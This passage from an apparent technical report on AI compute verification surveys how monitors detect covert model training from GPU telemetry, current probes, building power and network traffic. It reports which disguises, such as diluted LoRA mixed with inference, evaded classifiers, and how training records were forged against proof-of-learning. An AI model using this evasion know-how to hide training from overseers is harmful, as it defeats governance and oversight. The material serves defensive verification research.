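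Disguising a workload matters most where operators can't forge the readings, as with a cloud provider's telemetry or a guarded probe. To fool the monitor in those cases, they would have to change what the chip does.

### Holding out one disguise

A classifier usually recognises disguises it was trained on, so testing it on those reveals little about how well it would detect new ones. Testers therefore leave every recording of one disguise out of the training data. They train the classifier on ordinary work and all the other disguises, measure how often it detects the one they left out, and repeat this for each disguise. The held-out disguise represents one that an operator might invent after the verifier has built the monitor.

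Testers need a monitor's false-positive rate as well as its detection rate, because hardening a classifier can increase false alarms, as it did on prefill. They also need to know how much efficiency the operator loses by using each disguise, since one that always evades detection but makes training fifty times slower is hardly a threat. Neither of the two large studies reports all three figures for each disguise.

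### Five rounds against telemetry

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, recorded them, and refitted the classifier with the new recordings. This produced 20 families of strategies and 421 disguised runs. The table covers the disguises on a single chip. Four more families, all from the fourth round, spread training over several chips.

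| Round | What the new disguises weakened | Detection by the previous classifier | Detection when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level and timing | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Memory pattern, level and timing | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Share of time | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Several parts at once | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | Share of time, by an operator who had studied the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

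After the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise 100% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 98.90% detection rate in the main test, where the classifier had also been trained on other runs that used most of the disguises. The 100% rate may have been calculated over whole runs instead of windows, or may include runs from the classifier's training data.

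On held-out strategies, detection averaged 95.2% across the 18 families that did not require knowledge of the classifier and 65% across the two in which the operator knew the classifier. The average across all 20 families was 92.2%, which mostly reflects strategies that did not require this knowledge.

Detection fell below 90% for five families:

- 42.6% for diluted LoRA, designed with knowledge of the classifier;
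- 59.1% for training that kept the chip's activity low;
- 80.4% for training that steered the level of activity;
- 87.3% for training mixed with inference;
- 87.4% for full fine-tuning mixed with inference, designed with knowledge of the classifier.

Diluted LoRA weakens the training signature because LoRA's optimizer update is small and mixing in inference leaves little training in any one window.

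The lowest detection rates matter more than the average across families of disguises, which would predict the results of operators who chose at random. A determined operator would choose the disguise most likely to work. But operators can't be sure which disguises the verifier has already recorded, and using one of those would almost certainly get them caught.

The held-out strategies were also less novel than they sound, because several families are variations on the same idea. When Rahman and Tajdari held out diluted LoRA, for example, the classifier's training data still included full fine-tuning diluted in a similar way. The classifier might do worse against a strategy unlike any in its training data.

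Even a 42.6% detection rate might be enough to catch a long run. If that rate applied to each window independently, the monitor would flag about 51 of the 120 windows in an hour of disguised training, compared with about four in an hour of other work. But the 42.6% is an average over three variants. The average would be about the same if the monitor caught one variant every time and the other two only rarely, and an operator who used either of those two could train for weeks with few flags.

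### Four disguises against a current probe

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on all 17 of their language models and recorded the supply current ten times for each combination, giving 680 traces.

| What the disguise weakened | Classifier fitted only to undisguised work | Classifier that had learned the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer update's dip | 100% | 100% |
| Level and timing | 74–92% | 100% |
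| Share of time | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Share of time and size of update (diluted LoRA) | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals based on how much results varied between models. The 48–88% range is for the average, so some models may fall outside it. When the classifier was given examples of diluted LoRA on other models, it caught 86–100% of cases on new models. An unfamiliar disguise therefore reduced detection more than an unfamiliar model did.

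Most of the classifier's features summarise a whole five-second recording. In diluted LoRA the update takes up so little of the recording that it barely changes these summaries. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for a single dip:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest strength of the current's ripple ÷ its median strength)

The rule averages the lowest strength over a brief moment, so a single noisy reading doesn't count. If the ripple falls to a third of its usual strength, the depth is about 0.67. Forward and backward passes give depths near 0 because they are fairly steady. A chip that goes idle also produces a deep dip, but its remaining signal is mostly fast noise, while the signal during an update is mostly slow. The rule relabels a recording from inference to training only if the dip is both deep and dominated by slow fluctuations.

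Telemetry sampled once a second could not detect such a brief dip, so the rule gives the probe a real advantage. Without the rule, the probe's advantage is unclear, because its 48–88% is not much better than the 42.6% from telemetry, and the two studies diluted LoRA in different ways. Rahman and Tajdari's diluted version was also designed by someone who had studied the classifier.

### Whether the rule was tuned on the cases it catches

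Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold using only honest recordings. They chose the lowest dip depth at which the rule relabelled none of the inference or non-AI work. In this narrow sense, they did not tune the rule on the disguised training it catches.

However, they designed the rule for diluted LoRA, the one disguise their classifier often missed, and then reported its benefit on the same recordings. The 98–100% is therefore not a held-out result, unlike the 48–88%. A fairer test would fix the rule first and then have someone else design a new disguise, preferably one aimed at the dip.

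The rule also causes false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp chose its threshold so that it would add none on the recordings used to set it. When they set the threshold on some of the honest recordings and tested it on the rest, the false-positive rate of the classifier in the right-hand column rose by 2.5 percentage points. On a gaming computer used for three hours a day, that would mean about 54 more five-second windows falsely flagged each day. The increase could be different for a real chatbot service, because the inference recordings contained no decode.

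### An outside check

Kimpson tested five kinds of disguise on an H200 that was training a small language model. One classifier was trained on recordings of the same GPU, including its permitted work, but not on the disguise it was tested against. It detected training in every window for four of the disguises. It detected 76% of windows in the worst run for the fifth, which disturbed the timing of training steps. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in chatbot work, the longest of which lasted four minutes.

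Classifiers fitted to other recordings were much less dependable. Kimpson's refitted versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier were tested on three runs in which training and inference shared the GPU. The ordinary version flagged every window of two runs and none of the third. The hardened version, which had failed on prefill, flagged every window of all three. The classifier fitted to 300 new traces had also failed on prefill, and it flagged only 0.6% of windows in the run that the ordinary version had missed.

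Hardening does not always increase false alarms. Among the classifiers trained on the GPU's permitted work, the one also trained on disguised training flagged 5 text-generation windows (1.5%), while the unhardened one flagged 18 (5.3%). These counts are too small to show that hardening helped, but they suggest that a verifier who adds disguised training to a collection should also add the innocent work that most resembles it.

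Kimpson's results probably overstate how well a monitor would perform against a determined operator, because the disguises were not adapted to the classifiers and did not include diluted LoRA.

### What disguise costs

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much each disguise reduced throughput, the number of training tokens the GPU processed per second, compared with ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. Across four models, the disguises reduced throughput by 28% to 69%, so the same amount of training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise to detect, slowed training the most on three of the four models, reducing throughput by 62–69%. On the fourth, it reduced throughput by 34%.

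Comparing diluted LoRA with full fine-tuning understates how much the disguise slows training. LoRA needs only about two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, so undisguised LoRA could be up to 1.5 times as fast. A disguised run at 31% of the speed of full fine-tuning might therefore reach only about 20% of the speed of undisguised LoRA.

Throughput also does not measure how much the model learns from each token. In the simulated data centre described earlier, Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective disguise did not reduce throughput, but small-scale training runs using it needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same loss.

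An operator who disguises training could also lose less than the drop in throughput suggests. Some of that throughput goes to inference run only as cover, and a company with real customers could use their paid requests instead of inventing the work.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguise would be economically "unviable at frontier scale", but they did not measure the cost of any of their disguises. An operator who already has the chips may find a threefold slowdown tolerable. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling about threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the slowdown is roughly like starting a year later. That delay would be much more serious for a developer racing against competitors who train openly.

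On a personal device, the slowdown matters more because large runs already take so long. A gaming card that sustained 50 trillion operations a second would take more than six years to reach 10²² FLOP, or about 21 years with the largest measured slowdown. With the same slowdown, a small fine-tuning job that normally takes 90 minutes would take about five hours, so somebody could easily leave it running overnight.

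### Whether physics favours the defender

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy gives the defender a lasting advantage. Training on a token takes about three times as much energy as inference because of the backward pass. Operators can change when they use this energy or train less, but they cannot update the weights without it. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect energy to become more useful to the classifier as operators learn to disguise other features.

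The argument is right about what training requires, but the threefold ratio assumes equal numbers of tokens, and a power sensor doesn't count tokens. A monitor that measures only total energy can't tell training from inference on three times as much text.

A busy chip works near its power limit in both training and inference, so training's extra arithmetic mostly adds time rather than tripling the power draw. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training, but the difference depends on the kind of inference. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), prefill draws 80–90% of a GPU's rated power and decode 40–60%. A service that mostly processes long documents could therefore have an average power draw similar to that of training.

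Inference energy per token also varies widely. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that on an A100, decode used nearly all the energy of answering a request. A rough calculation shows how far decode can depart from the threefold ratio. The example is a model with seven billion weights running on an H100 rated at 700 watts. To generate a token for a single user, the chip must fetch 14 gigabytes of weights, which takes about 4 milliseconds and, at half the rated power, uses about 1.5 joules. In training, at 40% of its top arithmetic speed and full power, the chip processes a token in about 0.1 milliseconds and uses about 0.07 joules. Inference in this case takes roughly 20 times as much energy per token as training. Serving many users at once greatly reduces this ratio, because they share each fetch of the weights.

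Even the energy of a single operation isn't fixed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an A100 and found a 25-fold range, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the variation came from the number format, and much of the rest from the values being multiplied. They used these measurements to calculate how much hidden work a power meter could fail to exclude:

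hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose an operator declares 16-bit work that uses 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. Each operation may take between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the declared work alone could draw 144 to 287 watts. Overhead, such as the power an idle chip uses, adds another 41 watts of uncertainty, for a total of 184 watts. The least energy-intensive hidden operation takes 0.51 picojoules, so 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of them a second, which is 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The chip could run that many only because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

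The 1.16 figure is a worst case that real schedules may never reach. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also built pairs of real runs that used the same total energy, one with only the declared work and the other with hidden work added. The hidden work took up as much as 41% of the chip's capacity. A verifier who measured only total energy could not have detected it, even knowing exactly what the operator had declared.

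More information lowers the bound. If the hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, as large training runs normally do, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.66 of capacity. It falls to 0.34 if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed and can rerun the declared work and measure its energy, but no trustworthy way to observe clock speed from outside is ready for use. With further assumptions about overhead and the kind of hidden work, the bound falls to 0.059. At that rate, one A100 would need about 17 years to perform 10²² operations in secret, and a thousand A100s would need about six days.

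Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on energy less than their argument suggests, since the forest that separates training from inference uses the rhythm of the power draw rather than its absolute level. A disguise can make the rhythm of updates fainter, and LoRA can make each update smaller, but any gradient-based training still needs some updates. The operator therefore has to use some energy on them, but the monitor may not detect it.

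### Operators who adapt after deployment

Rahman and Tajdari wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. They did not test custom low-level code, which would give an operator finer control over what the chip does at each moment. Gargiulo and Kulp also call for tests of finer manipulation. Their dip rule in particular depends on the optimizer update looking much as it does in standard software.

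The results also depend on whether the operator or the verifier adapts last. In the fifth round, the operator had studied the classifier from the fourth, and that classifier caught as little as 6% of the new disguises. It reached the 43–87% detection rate only after Rahman and Tajdari refitted it with examples of related disguises. An operator who obtains the current classifier therefore has a large advantage until the verifier replaces it.

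Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as a "disaster scenario", equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. A developer would not need to steal a published classifier, and Rahman and Tajdari released theirs so that others could look for weaknesses. Publication is a good way to find faults, but a regulator would be wise to deploy a version fitted to additional, unpublished recordings and to replace it regularly.

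Replacing it would be harder than in the study, where the same researchers played both sides and the defender received labelled recordings of each new disguise. A real verifier would have to discover a disguise before learning from it, and the most successful disguises raise the fewest alarms. The verifier could hire people to invent disguises, but they might not think of the ones that operators use.

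The operator had access to the classifier in only one of the five rounds. Rahman and Tajdari want more such rounds to find out whether the classifier's resistance improves over time or an informed operator can always evade it, and how much speed the operator would have to give up.

A verifier can make up for some of this delay by keeping old readings. Nine telemetry signals recorded once a second take up about a gigabyte per GPU per year, so the verifier could run each improved classifier on all the stored readings. It might then catch an operator months after the disguise first worked, although the model would already exist by then.

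## Detecting training split across many devices

The tests described so far mostly concern a single chip. The largest training runs use many thousands of chips, and a developer trying to avoid a limit could spread a run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. How well this works depends on how much data the sites have to exchange.

### How chips share a run

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide a training run. Each chip keeps a full copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients and make the same update, which keeps the copies identical. With eight billion weights and 16-bit gradients, each chip has to send at least 16 gigabytes per training step. A 400-gigabit-per-second data-centre link carries that in a third of a second, but a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second needs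 about 36 minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over the internet would take 5,000 years.

If the model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, developers also divide the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the chip that holds the next layers.

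DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) makes data parallelism practical over slow connections. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their weights and continue from the result. This cuts communication about a hundredfold, and sites can also compress the changes before sending them. If the sites training the eight-billion-weight model averaged every 100 steps and compressed the changes 150-fold, each would upload about 107 megabytes each time, which would take 14 seconds on the same home connection.

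### Training runs over the internet so far

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model of 72 billion weights trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that the run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and calls it the largest published DiLoCo-based run as of May 2026. That is nearly half the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training. Anyone with the expensive hardware required could join. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), about 20 participants each ran eight B200 data-centre chips.

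Some groups have announced larger models. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a distributed training run for a model with 100 billion weights, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported a plan to train a model ten times that size.

A smaller run is more relevant to personal devices. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, reports training a model of 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The 330 contributing machines mostly had consumer GPUs and ordinary internet connections, and they joined and left throughout the run. Assuming six operations per weight per token, the training took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. The average contributor did about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1% of that level.

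### How many gaming cards a forbidden run would need

The minimum number of cards is:

cards = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second × seconds × share of time in use)

Suppose a fast gaming card performs 80 trillion useful operations a second. It would perform about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in six months of continuous work, so reaching 10²⁴ in that time would take about 800 cards. That speed is optimistic. *Agora* reports about 170,000 tokens a second, which works out to an average of 27 trillion useful operations a second for each of the 330 machines. The machines were somewhat faster than this while connected, since they were not all connected at once.

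| Useful operations per second per card | 10²⁴ FLOP, full time | 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the time | 10²⁶ FLOP, full time | 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 trillion | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| 27 trillion | 2,300 | 23,000 | 230,000 | 2.3 million |

A company could buy 800 cards, and a popular project could recruit 8,000 volunteers. Finding 800,000 would be much harder. That is about one in six of the desktop GPUs NVIDIA shipped in the 2023 quarter mentioned earlier.

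These are minimum numbers because dispersed training also learns less from each operation. Rahman models the loss by multiplying several factors, each between 0 and 1:

- Averaging infrequently lets the copies drift apart, which costs about 2–10%.
- Compressing the changes 150-fold costs about 1%.
- Averaging many copies is usually the largest loss. This factor ranges from 0.90 with few copies of a large model down to 0.15 with many.
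- Dividing the model between sites adds a further loss, because the sites have to compress the intermediate results they pass on.

Limited memory can also make training less efficient, because when every site has to hold the whole model, the developer may have to train a small model on far more text than is efficient. The table gives three of Rahman's cheapest set-ups for a run of up to two years. Every site has a connection of 100 megabits a second. None has more computing power than 16 H100s, so none would have to register under the draft treaty.

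| Target, after losses from dispersal | Sites | Share of computation left after those losses | Efficient training that would give an equally good model | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $3.8 billion |

The top row is the most worrying for the treaty because two small rooms of equipment would be enough to break its main limit. The bottom row is much less certain because Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, and the largest set-ups go far beyond that.

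Rahman did not model gaming cards, which have much less memory. At 16 bytes per weight, a 32-gigabyte RTX 5090 can train at most two billion weights. Training a model that small with 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 83 trillion tokens, and Rahman thinks developers have not yet collected even tens of trillions of unique tokens from the open web. A large run on gaming cards would therefore have to split the model across them, as *Agora* did. *Agora* processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized cluster of H100s.

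### What one device can show

In a DiLoCo run, every device performs complete training steps, so a good classifier should flag each one. But a correct flag doesn't reveal the size of the run. A card in the run that performs 80 trillion operations a second for 2.4 hours a day does about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in six months, or about 1/80 of the treaty's lowest threshold. A hobbyist's card that fine-tunes image generators at that rate for 2.4 hours every evening does the same amount, and the two cards' power and memory readings may look the same.

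The verifier needs evidence that the devices are training the same model. Adding up all the training on home computers would not provide it, because 8,000 independent hobbyists would together also reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The most direct evidence is the data the devices exchange, but most internet traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider normally sees only how much data moves, when, and between which addresses.

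Rahman estimates that a site in a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP would need less than 40 megabits a second of bandwidth, compared with an average American upload speed of 57. Participants could also make the traffic irregular without slowing the training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that one earlier run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. To link home computers to the same run, a verifier would need to combine training alarms from each computer with records of whom each household exchanges data with. That would be far more intrusive than reading a graphics card's temperature and power.

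Open projects are easier to find than secret ones because they have to advertise for participants, and a regulator can join as easily as anyone else. A secret run would have to rely on the organiser's own hardware, on people the organiser trusted, or on computers used without their owners' knowledge.

### Chips in one building

The evidence for detection is much stronger when all the chips are in one place. Rahman and Tajdari tested four families of disguise on machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs. Some disguises moved work between chips or spread their communication over time to make each chip look less busy with training. The previous round's classifier caught 71–100% of the disguised training. After they refitted it, it caught 99.6–100% of each family, even when they left that family out of the data used for refitting.

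Rahman and Tajdari say this is because the classifier learned to recognise traffic between chips on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. However, none of their nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have picked up indirect effects, such as changes in power while chips wait for data. As with the single-chip disguises, holding one family out left closely related ones in the training data. The result is encouraging for a single server, but it doesn't show that a monitor could link servers in different places to the same training run.

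A meter on a whole building's power supply could detect larger runs. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate simultaneously, then all wait while they exchange gradients. Kimpson and colleagues modelled a training run's power as falling by about 30% and recovering roughly once a second. They measured a swing of only about 0.4% on a single A100, so most of this signal comes from synchronisation.

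The rhythm drifts, because every step waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat. A test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a changing frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

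score = (total prominence along the path − total size of its jumps) ÷ number of frames

Prominence is the logarithm of a fluctuation's strength relative to the typical strength in the same frame. Jumps count against a path because a real training rhythm changes gradually, while random peaks in inference appear all over the range.

The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. It needs at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, which is the rate of built-in telemetry and smart plugs, detection fell to 33%.

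A 1% rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at every facility. To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues compared each window with 5,000 simulated windows in which inference replaced the main training run, and calculated p, roughly the share of those that scored at least as high. They then multiplied together a factor for each window:

factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The monitor multiplies its running evidence value by 5 after a score that only one in 100 training-free windows would reach, and by about 0.7 after a typical score. It raises an alarm when the value passes 1,000. It raised three alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the main training run.

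The strongest disguise made the rhythm irregular and hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. It worked less well over longer periods, and the test caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. The test would probably never catch most of the remaining 13%, because evidence against them did not build up on average. Whether a run escaped depended on its step rate, so an operator who could choose that rate might escape considerably more than 13% of the time.

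In the small-scale tests mentioned earlier, this disguise needed 93% more computation. A related disguise needed 267% more but hid only 55% of windows, and within six hours the monitor had caught every run that used it. A disguise that uses more computation is therefore not necessarily more effective.

All the detection rates come from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real service. Their method also covers only synchronised training. Sites in a DiLoCo run take most of their training steps independently, so their combined power draw would probably lack a shared rhythm.

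Workloads other than training can also have a rhythm, as with the steady prefill and bulk test runs mentioned earlier. The A100's own power control also made its power rise and fall about once every two to three seconds whenever the load varied. This effect should matter less in a large facility. If 10,000 cards fluctuate independently, their combined fluctuation is only about 100 times that of one card, compared with 10,000 times if they are synchronised.

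Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each facility's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Inspectors would need access to the hardware to make the list, and the monitoring could then miss training that has the same rhythm as something on it. The meter also can't distinguish a permitted fine-tuning job from a forbidden run, because it doesn't measure how large a run is.

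### Splitting a run between cloud providers

A customer could divide a training run between several cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports on large transactions. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could catch it largely with information they already collect.

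Their scheme builds on Heim and colleagues' proposal. Each provider would record every job that exceeded a limit for total computation, speed or data traffic between machines. The providers would share these records or send them to a regulator. For each customer, the regulator would add up jobs that ran one after another and simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total crossed the legal threshold, inspectors would investigate.

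Seferis and Fist point out that disguising a training job can add activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs, so a large disguised job would still exceed the limits. Rahman and Tajdari object that the defence fails if a provider cannot recognise training on its own chips. This objection seems too strong, because the limits apply to a job's size, not its signature. But without a reliable classifier, the scheme would send inspectors to many customers who only run large inference services. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect that very few companies can afford the largest runs.

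Linking the parts is harder because the method adds up the jobs of one known customer, so investigators would first have to discover that two apparently unrelated companies were working together. The method also depends on competing providers in different countries sharing records. Seferis and Fist see record sharing mainly as a political problem, while *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that detection will be difficult without it.

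Progress in low-communication training has also weakened part of Seferis and Fist's argument. They considered a 500-fold reduction in communication and expected even a 1,000-fold one to leave noticeable traffic. Rahman's set-up for 10²⁵ FLOP averages the copies every 19 steps and compresses the changes 150-fold, which together reduce communication about 2,850-fold. A site using 40 megabits a second would still exchange about 430 gigabytes a day. A provider who knew which two customers to compare might notice that, but many ordinary online services move as much. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if sites needed to exchange almost nothing, and that small fragments would make detection harder.

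Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who owns the chips. Seferis and Fist assume that developers rent from fewer than ten large providers. Rahman considers a developer that buys its own chips, so no provider can report it, and keeps each site below the registration limit. Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic or limiting its speed to help little in that case, and recommends tracking chips from the factory, rewarding whistleblowers and requiring registration of any site with a lot of GPU memory.

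Some critics doubt that any such controls can last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an argument that AI computing is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. It warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if dispersed training keeps improving.

### Finding small sites from the power grid

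Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a site with 16 H100s draws only about 26 kilowatts, including cooling. That is still about 20 times what the average American household draws, and it continues day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power when they are closed. Of 796 larger buildings with measured data, only six had a load as steady as such a site would have.

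Electricity companies already find hidden loads of this size. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, which helped it cut theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each growing site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts.

An operator could instead place the chips inside a business that already uses much more power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use at least five times as much as a 16-chip site and could hide one. Inspectors would then have to visit sites at random. If every visit to a hidden site uncovers it, their chance of finding at least one is about:

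chance = 1 − (1 − share of possible hosts inspected)^(number of hidden sites)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 131 hidden sites, and inspecting 2,649 hosts a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites. For the same chance of finding one, inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year, close to the 30,000 that the American workplace-safety agency makes. Rahman's two-site run of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 91,000 visits a year. Random inspection therefore works well against very large dispersed runs but poorly at the draft treaty's limit, where inspectors would need a tip-off or records of who bought the chips.

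Parshall's figures also show that a limit on memory is a serious obstacle only to the largest training runs. Limiting each site to 1,280 gigabytes of GPU memory raises the number of sites needed from 13 to 15 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, from 131 to 298 for 10²⁶, and from about 1,300 to nearly 34,000 for 10²⁷.

Grid monitoring would not find training on home computers. A gaming computer that draws 600 watts for 2.4 hours a day adds 60 watts, averaged over the day, to a typical household's consumption, an increase of 5%. Together, 8,000 such computers would use about as much electricity as 18 of Parshall's 16-chip sites, but no owner's bill would look unusual.

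## Verifying a training record with proof-of-learning

Power readings and network traffic can suggest that a chip is training, but they reveal little about the size of the run or the data it uses. An operator who keeps good records could document both. The verifier needs a way to check those records without repeating the whole run, which would take as much computation as the original training.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed such a check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to let developers hand out parts of a training run to computers they don't trust. In both cases, the likely cheater claims to have done training that they haven't.

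### Repeating selected steps

During training, the operator saves:

- the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints;
- a list of which examples went into each batch, in order;
- a hash of those examples, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data;
- the settings, such as the optimizer and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

The operator encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date, so that nobody else can copy it and the operator can't secretly change it later.

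The verifier first checks the starting weights. A new model should start from random numbers, and a standard statistical test can usually detect earlier training. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, one image classifier failed the test after seven updates on average and another after a single update. A model that starts from existing weights also needs the earlier model's training record, so the records form a chain.

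The verifier then loads a checkpoint, repeats the training that follows it and compares the result with the next checkpoint. For a single step, the record passes if:

d(W_{i+1}, g(W_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

Here W_i and W_{i+1} are the recorded weights before and after the training step g, and x_i is the batch. The function d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the largest distance the verifier will tolerate.

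For example, a model with one weight, w, might predict y as w times x. The record lists w = 0.5, a batch with one example (x = 2, y = 3) and a learning rate of 0.01. The model predicts 1, so its error is −2. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8, and the update moves the weight to 0.5 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.58. If ε is 0.001, the step passes if the next checkpoint contains 0.5801, which is 0.0001 away from 0.58, but fails if it contains 0.62, which is 0.04 away.

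Jia and colleagues recommend repeating the parts of each epoch (one pass through the training data) in which the weights changed most. Updates in honest training tend to be small, and a forger who takes shortcuts probably has to make a large one somewhere.

### Why an honest repeat doesn't match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of arithmetic units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Even the same chip may not always use the same order.

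The differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. Jia and colleagues measured how far a repeated run ends up from the original for a small image classifier, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. When they repeated one step at a time, the distance was about 0.001. When they repeated the entire run of 78,000 steps from the same starting weights and in the same order, it reached 0.955. Software settings that force a fixed order of operations reduced this only to 0.569, slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

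The verifier therefore has to check short segments and choose an ε larger than the biggest error in honest repeats but well below the distance between unrelated models. The verifier can measure the error in honest repeats by running the same segment on several chips. The right ε depends on the model, the data, the hardware and the number of steps between checkpoints, so it has to be calibrated for each kind of training run.

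### What checking costs

The share of the training that the verifier repeats is:

share repeated = segments checked per epoch × steps per segment ÷ steps per epoch

Jia and colleagues' classifiers trained for 390 steps per epoch. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 39 steps and the verifier checked one segment per epoch, the verifier would repeat 10% of the training. For a run that used 10,000 chips for a month, the verifier would need 1,000 chips for a month.

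Checkpoints of large models also need a lot of storage. To resume training with Adam, the operator has to save each weight and its two running averages, or 12 bytes per weight. A checkpoint of a model with eight billion weights therefore takes up 96 gigabytes, and a hundred of them take up 9.6 terabytes. However, developers already save checkpoints in case a run crashes. Jia and colleagues found that saving one per epoch, which is common practice, kept the error well below 1.

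### Records that passed without the training

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as the training itself. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records that passed the check using much less computation than the honest operator had used. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included all seven researchers behind the original scheme, reported further failures in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the weaknesses they found are systemic, and fixing them properly depends on a better understanding of how optimization works.

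The check can miss discrepancies because the verifier repeats only part of the run and because ε also allows differences that don't come from rounding. With a stricter ε, the verifier would allow fewer of these differences but reject honest operators more often.

An operator who wants to hide a forbidden run may also be willing to forge a training record even if the forgery takes more compute than training the model, whereas a thief would gain nothing from doing so. Shavit points out that somebody breaking a ban might willingly use twice the compute, once for the forbidden run and again for a false record of a permitted one. Jia and colleagues aimed to make forgery take as much compute as training, but that would not stop this operator.

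### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to close these gaps. Their goal, proof of training data, is to establish which data produced a model, even if the operator can use more computation than the original run did.

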